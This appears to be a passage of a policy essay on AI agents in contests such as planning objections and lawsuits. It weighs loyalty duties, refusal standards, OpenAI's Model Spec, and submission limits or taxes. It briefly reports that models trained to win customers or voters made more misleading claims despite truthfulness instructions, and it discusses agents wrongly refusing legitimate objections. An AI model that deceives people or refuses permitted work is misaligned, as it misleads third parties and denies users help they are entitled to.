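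Korinek and Balwit take this view partly because a society has no complete ranking of what it wants. Suppose a council can allow a resident's extension, require a smaller one, or refuse it. One neighbour prefers the options in that order. Another prefers shrinking, then refusing, then allowing, and a third prefers refusing, then allowing, then shrinking. Two of the three prefer allowing to shrinking, two prefer shrinking to refusing, and two prefer refusing to allowing, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit ask that AI systems respect only the rankings on which people broadly agree.

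This test is easy to pass in a contest, because most people agree that residents may object to a neighbour's plans and that the neighbour may answer, but not on how much writing is too much. Both sides' agents could pass and still produce the outcome in the bottom row of the adoption table, where both principals have paid for AI and the reader has ten times as much to read. That outcome fails the ideal benchmark that Korinek and Balwit also describe, which weighs the good and bad effects on everyone.

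LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned without asking for whom and what is sacrificed. A system that performs openly and almost perfectly can still be misaligned because it serves one group while harming others. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage such conflicts, since better model design can't remove them.

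### An AI representative for everyone

Some AI safety researchers worry about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over companies and governments as these come to rely on AI instead. One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative loyal to them. Kulveit thinks this would help a little but not solve the problem (*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, 2025).

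Companies and states will also have AI representatives, and they can spend more on them than individuals can. Someone who sues a large company today probably faces a better legal team, but human ability limits what that team can do. Kulveit expects a person with a cheap model to lose to a company that runs the best model with as much computing as it can use. A company's agents can also share information and follow one plan, while the agents of thousands of people with different goals may struggle to work together. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to protect their influence.

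The raffle model suggests that the result depends on whose costs fall faster. Suppose a page of legal argument costs a company $1 and an individual, who has to learn the law first, $10. The individual wins 9% of the time. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents for the company and 20 cents for the individual, the individual's chance rises to 33%. If a better model cuts the company's cost to 1 cent while the individual still pays 20 cents, the individual's chance falls to 5%. Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how differences in AI power affect what each side can get.

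There are reasons to be more hopeful than Kulveit. Many people now have no representative, so even a mediocre one may be a large improvement. Since chatbots arrived, the number of quick settlements in US federal cases that people bring without a lawyer has more than doubled, but so has the number of dismissals. Krier's argument about easier bargaining also applies to coordination, because agents could bring together thousands of people who would never have organised themselves. In the negotiation experiments, the stronger model did not always get the larger share. But those experiments compared models in short bargains over one contract, and a company with a large budget has a bigger advantage in a lawsuit that lasts for years.

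### Fifty objections to a building permit

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to draft 50 objections to a neighbour's plan to add a storey. The objections are lawful and contain no lies, but they are weak. For example, one says the roof tiles won't quite match, and another says the scaffolding might disturb some birds. A planning officer has to read each one, which takes 20 minutes and costs $20, or $1,000 for all 50.

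An agent that follows a standard of loyal service within the law drafts all 50 and leaves the officer to decide which have merit. The user is at no disadvantage if the neighbour has an agent too. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that users can't yet count on such loyalty. Amazon's shopping agent, for example, can buy from other companies' websites, but Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. The paper calls for a legal duty on developers and deployers of agents to act in their users' best interests, with no undisclosed conflicts. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would similarly bar agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. These duties would protect the user from the company behind the agent but do nothing for the neighbour or the planning officer.

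A loyal agent might still advise against sending 50 objections. If officers judge objections by their content, three good points will probably serve the user better. But if politicians decide and they count letters, as some board members may have done in the South Coast case, a loyal agent would have to tell the user that too.

Lawyers must be loyal to their clients within professional limits. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adapted, forbid lawyers to lie to a court or bring frivolous claims. A weak claim is not necessarily frivolous, and lawyers may argue in good faith for a change in the law, so many of the 50 objections would be acceptable. Another rule bars tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. An agent following that rule would refuse to help a user who wanted to burden the neighbour with paperwork, but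 could help one who hoped that one of the objections would succeed. However, the agent can judge a user's purpose only by what the user says, and users would soon learn not to admit that they wanted to burden the neighbour.

An agent that is banned from making meritless claims has to judge merit before anyone else does, and it will make mistakes. Suppose users want to send an office 100 objections, of which 20 are good, and their agents judge nine out of ten correctly. The agents block 72 weak objections and 2 good ones. The office reads 26 objections instead of 100 and saves $1,480, so the screening is worthwhile if losing a good objection does less than $740 of harm on average. Losing an objection that points out a fire risk could easily do more harm than that. Every lawyer Nan Zhong approached turned down his cases against the universities, though some may have declined because of the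 cost rather than the merits. An agent as selective as those lawyers would have stopped a claim that a judge later allowed to continue in part.

Professional rules apply to the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit, who all need a licence and can lose it, so the rules don't put one side at a disadvantage. AI agents have no licence, and a user whose agent refuses a request can try another company's agent or download a free model. Refusing to invent evidence still seems worthwhile, because some users won't look elsewhere and the company avoids taking part in a fraud. Refusing to draft a weak objection has a smaller benefit and risks blocking a good objection.

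An agent that weighed the costs to third parties would need to know much more. Suppose the 50 objections raise the chance that the office refuses the permit by five percentage points. If the extension is worth $40,000 to the neighbour and would cost the user $10,000 in lost light, the objections gain the user $500 on average but cost the neighbour $2,000 and the office $1,000, so the agent should refuse to help. If the extension is worth only $5,000 to the neighbour and would cost the user $30,000, the user gains $1,500, the neighbour loses $250 and the office still pays $1,000, so the agent should help. But unlike the planning officer, who can hear both sides, the agent hears only from the user, who has a good reason to claim $30,000.

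This standard also puts a user at a disadvantage if the other side's agent doesn't follow it. In the adoption example, the side without AI wins 9% of the time. If one side's agent refuses to help in order to spare the reader, the reader saves about $20, but the user loses about $24, excluding the tool's fee, and most of that goes to the rival. A property developer whose agent refused could pay people to write its submissions, while a tenant who relies on a free chatbot might have no other help.

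Finally, an agent could limit itself to what would be acceptable if every agent did it. It would then need to judge the number of objections but not the merit of each one. Suppose the office handles 40 applications a month and each affects 10 households. One letter from each household makes 400 letters, which take about 133 hours to read, less than one full-time job. Fifty from each household make 20,000 letters, which take about 6,700 hours, or roughly 40 full-time jobs. The agent would therefore offer to write one letter with the user's best points, which seems a sensible response. California's new law on AI in public comments uses a similar idea, requiring the volume to be consistent with one person's ordinary participation.

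But the answer depends on how the agent describes what it is doing. Sending 50 objections fails the test, while helping a worried resident explain all their concerns seems to pass, even though one long letter could contain the same 50 objections.

Users also have a reason to leave an agent that limits itself. In the raffle example, each side nets $47.50 if both agents keep to the 25 units each side produced before AI. If only one agent does, its rival produces about 133 units and nets $70.88. The restrained side wins 16% of the time and nets $13.31, compared with $25 if neither agent limited itself. Suppose one company imposes the limit and serves 60% of users, including 60% of any user's rivals. A user who stays nets about $34 on average, while one who switches to an unrestricted agent nets about $53. Everyone would prefer a limit that applied to all agents, but each user does better with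 an agent that ignores it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers who build products on the models, then the user's. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, later updates have dealt mainly with teenage users, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

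OpenAI's position on serving one side is close to the loyal-service standard. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write it, and refusing because the limit might hold back growth counts as a violation. Writing a single objection to the neighbour's extra storey would clearly be acceptable too. The model may push back if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

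OpenAI rules out weighing everyone's interests as a general goal for its models. They should consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but never act directly on that aim unless told to. They also may not enforce laws or morality. When carrying out tasks, they should prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. This protects third parties from careless side effects more than from the user's own aims.

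Some of OpenAI's limits on its models resemble lawyers' rules. If a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline and offer to explain how to appeal. By default, models should not mislead third parties, but a user or developer can override this with an explicit instruction, whereas a lawyer's client can't waive the rule against lying to a court. When the default is overridden, OpenAI relies on its separate usage policies to stop people misleading others with the text.

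The rules on political persuasion are stricter. A model may write a speech supporting a candidate for a general audience, but it may not write a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The usage policies also prohibit campaigning and lobbying, including political messages produced at scale. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It isn't clear whether 50 objections to one permit would break any of these rules.

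OpenAI does consider the effect of a model repeating the same behaviour many times, but mainly as an argument against refusing. OpenAI says models should not avoid a subject if doing so in many conversations could push some opinions out of public debate. Its guidance on arguing for one side has no similar test for helping, such as whether planning offices could cope if a model drafted 50 objections for everyone who asked. OpenAI considers spam hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because the harm depends on how people later use the text, so it deals with spam mainly at the system level. This makes sense when one account produces 20,000 letters, but it would not catch 20,000 accounts that each produce a few, which is closer to what has happened in the courts.

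OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI is better widely available than in the hands of a few. Wide access would help the side that wins only 9% of the time, since both sides would have AI and the odds would be even again. But it would not reduce what they spend or how much the reader has to read.

### Changing the rules of the contest

A planning office can limit what everyone sends it, whichever AI they use. The table compares such a limit with restraint by one agent, using the raffle example with a $100 prize. Each unit costs 10 cents to make with AI and costs the reader 5 cents. The last column shows the total gains to the contestants and the public minus the reader's costs, excluding fees for AI tools.

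| | Units | A nets | B nets | Reader pays | Tax raised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |
| Only B's agent keeps to 25 units | 158 | $70.88 | $13.31 | $7.91 | $0 | $76.28 |
| A rule limits each side to 25 units | 50 | $47.50 | $47.50 | $2.50 | $0 | $92.50 |
| A tax of 90 cents a unit | 50 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $2.50 | $45.00 | $92.50 |

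B's restraint reduces the waste, but it leaves B worse off and gives A most of the benefit. A limit on both sides saves more and keeps the odds even. The tax saves as much as the limit and leaves the contestants no worse off than they were without it, because they spend $50 either way. With the tax, $45 of that goes to the public instead of into extra pages, and the office would need only a small part of the $45 to cover its reading.

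Korinek and Balwit favour taxes over bans when some of an activity is useful but people would otherwise do too much of it, and suggest paying the revenue to those harmed. But a charge per page would discourage a tenant more than a property developer, so it would need exemptions, which the developer's allies might use. The table also leaves out any value the pages might have to anyone else. Compared with no limit, the rule removes 450 units that cost 15 cents each to make and read. If they were worth more than that to the public, for example because they revealed safety problems, the limit would do more harm than good.

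Existing filing fees have not stopped the growth in AI-assisted cases in US federal courts, or stopped people from sending long AI-written appeals to Ireland's environmental information commissioner. Both charge one fee per case, so extra pages add nothing to the bill. A fee that rose with the number of pages would target the long filings that AI has made easy to produce, but there is no good test of such a fee.

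Limits on length have a longer record than the cap on submissions to arXiv, which dates only from October 2026. US federal appeals courts generally limit a side's main brief to 13,000 words, which shows that such limits are workable, but not how much waste they prevent. Length limits can exclude useful evidence, and people can get round them by splitting one long letter into several short ones under different names. To stop that, an office has to verify identities, which discourages some genuine objectors. In the South Coast case, hardly anyone replied when the district checked.

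The evidence for shared agents is better but comes from simulations. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, Anthropic's models achieved more than twice as much when a single agent served everyone as when each person had their own. But those people belonged to one organisation, and two neighbours in a dispute might not trust the same agent. If they did, each could tell it their concerns in private, and it might find that frosted glass in one window would satisfy both. Optum's trial at the Cleveland Clinic suggests that common rules can help without a shared agent, though Optum reported the results itself. Batch auctions for shares have a clear estimated benefit, but the estimate comes from a calculation rather than from results at an exchange that adopted them.

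There is less evidence that agents can hold back on their own. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but most still made more misleading claims after being trained to win customers or voters. In the software experiment, separate agents did nearly as well as possible only when a manager with authority over all of them set the priorities.

Korinek and Balwit argue for rules on AI systems as well as on the people who use them. One lending algorithm, for example, is easier to check for bias than many loan officers. Such rules are well suited to preventing lies and impersonation, which an agent can often recognise in a single request. They are less suited to limiting the number of objections, because each agent sees only its own user's letters, while the office sees them all. If the office accepted one letter of up to 1,000 words from each household, a loyal agent could help its user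 choose the best of the 50 points.
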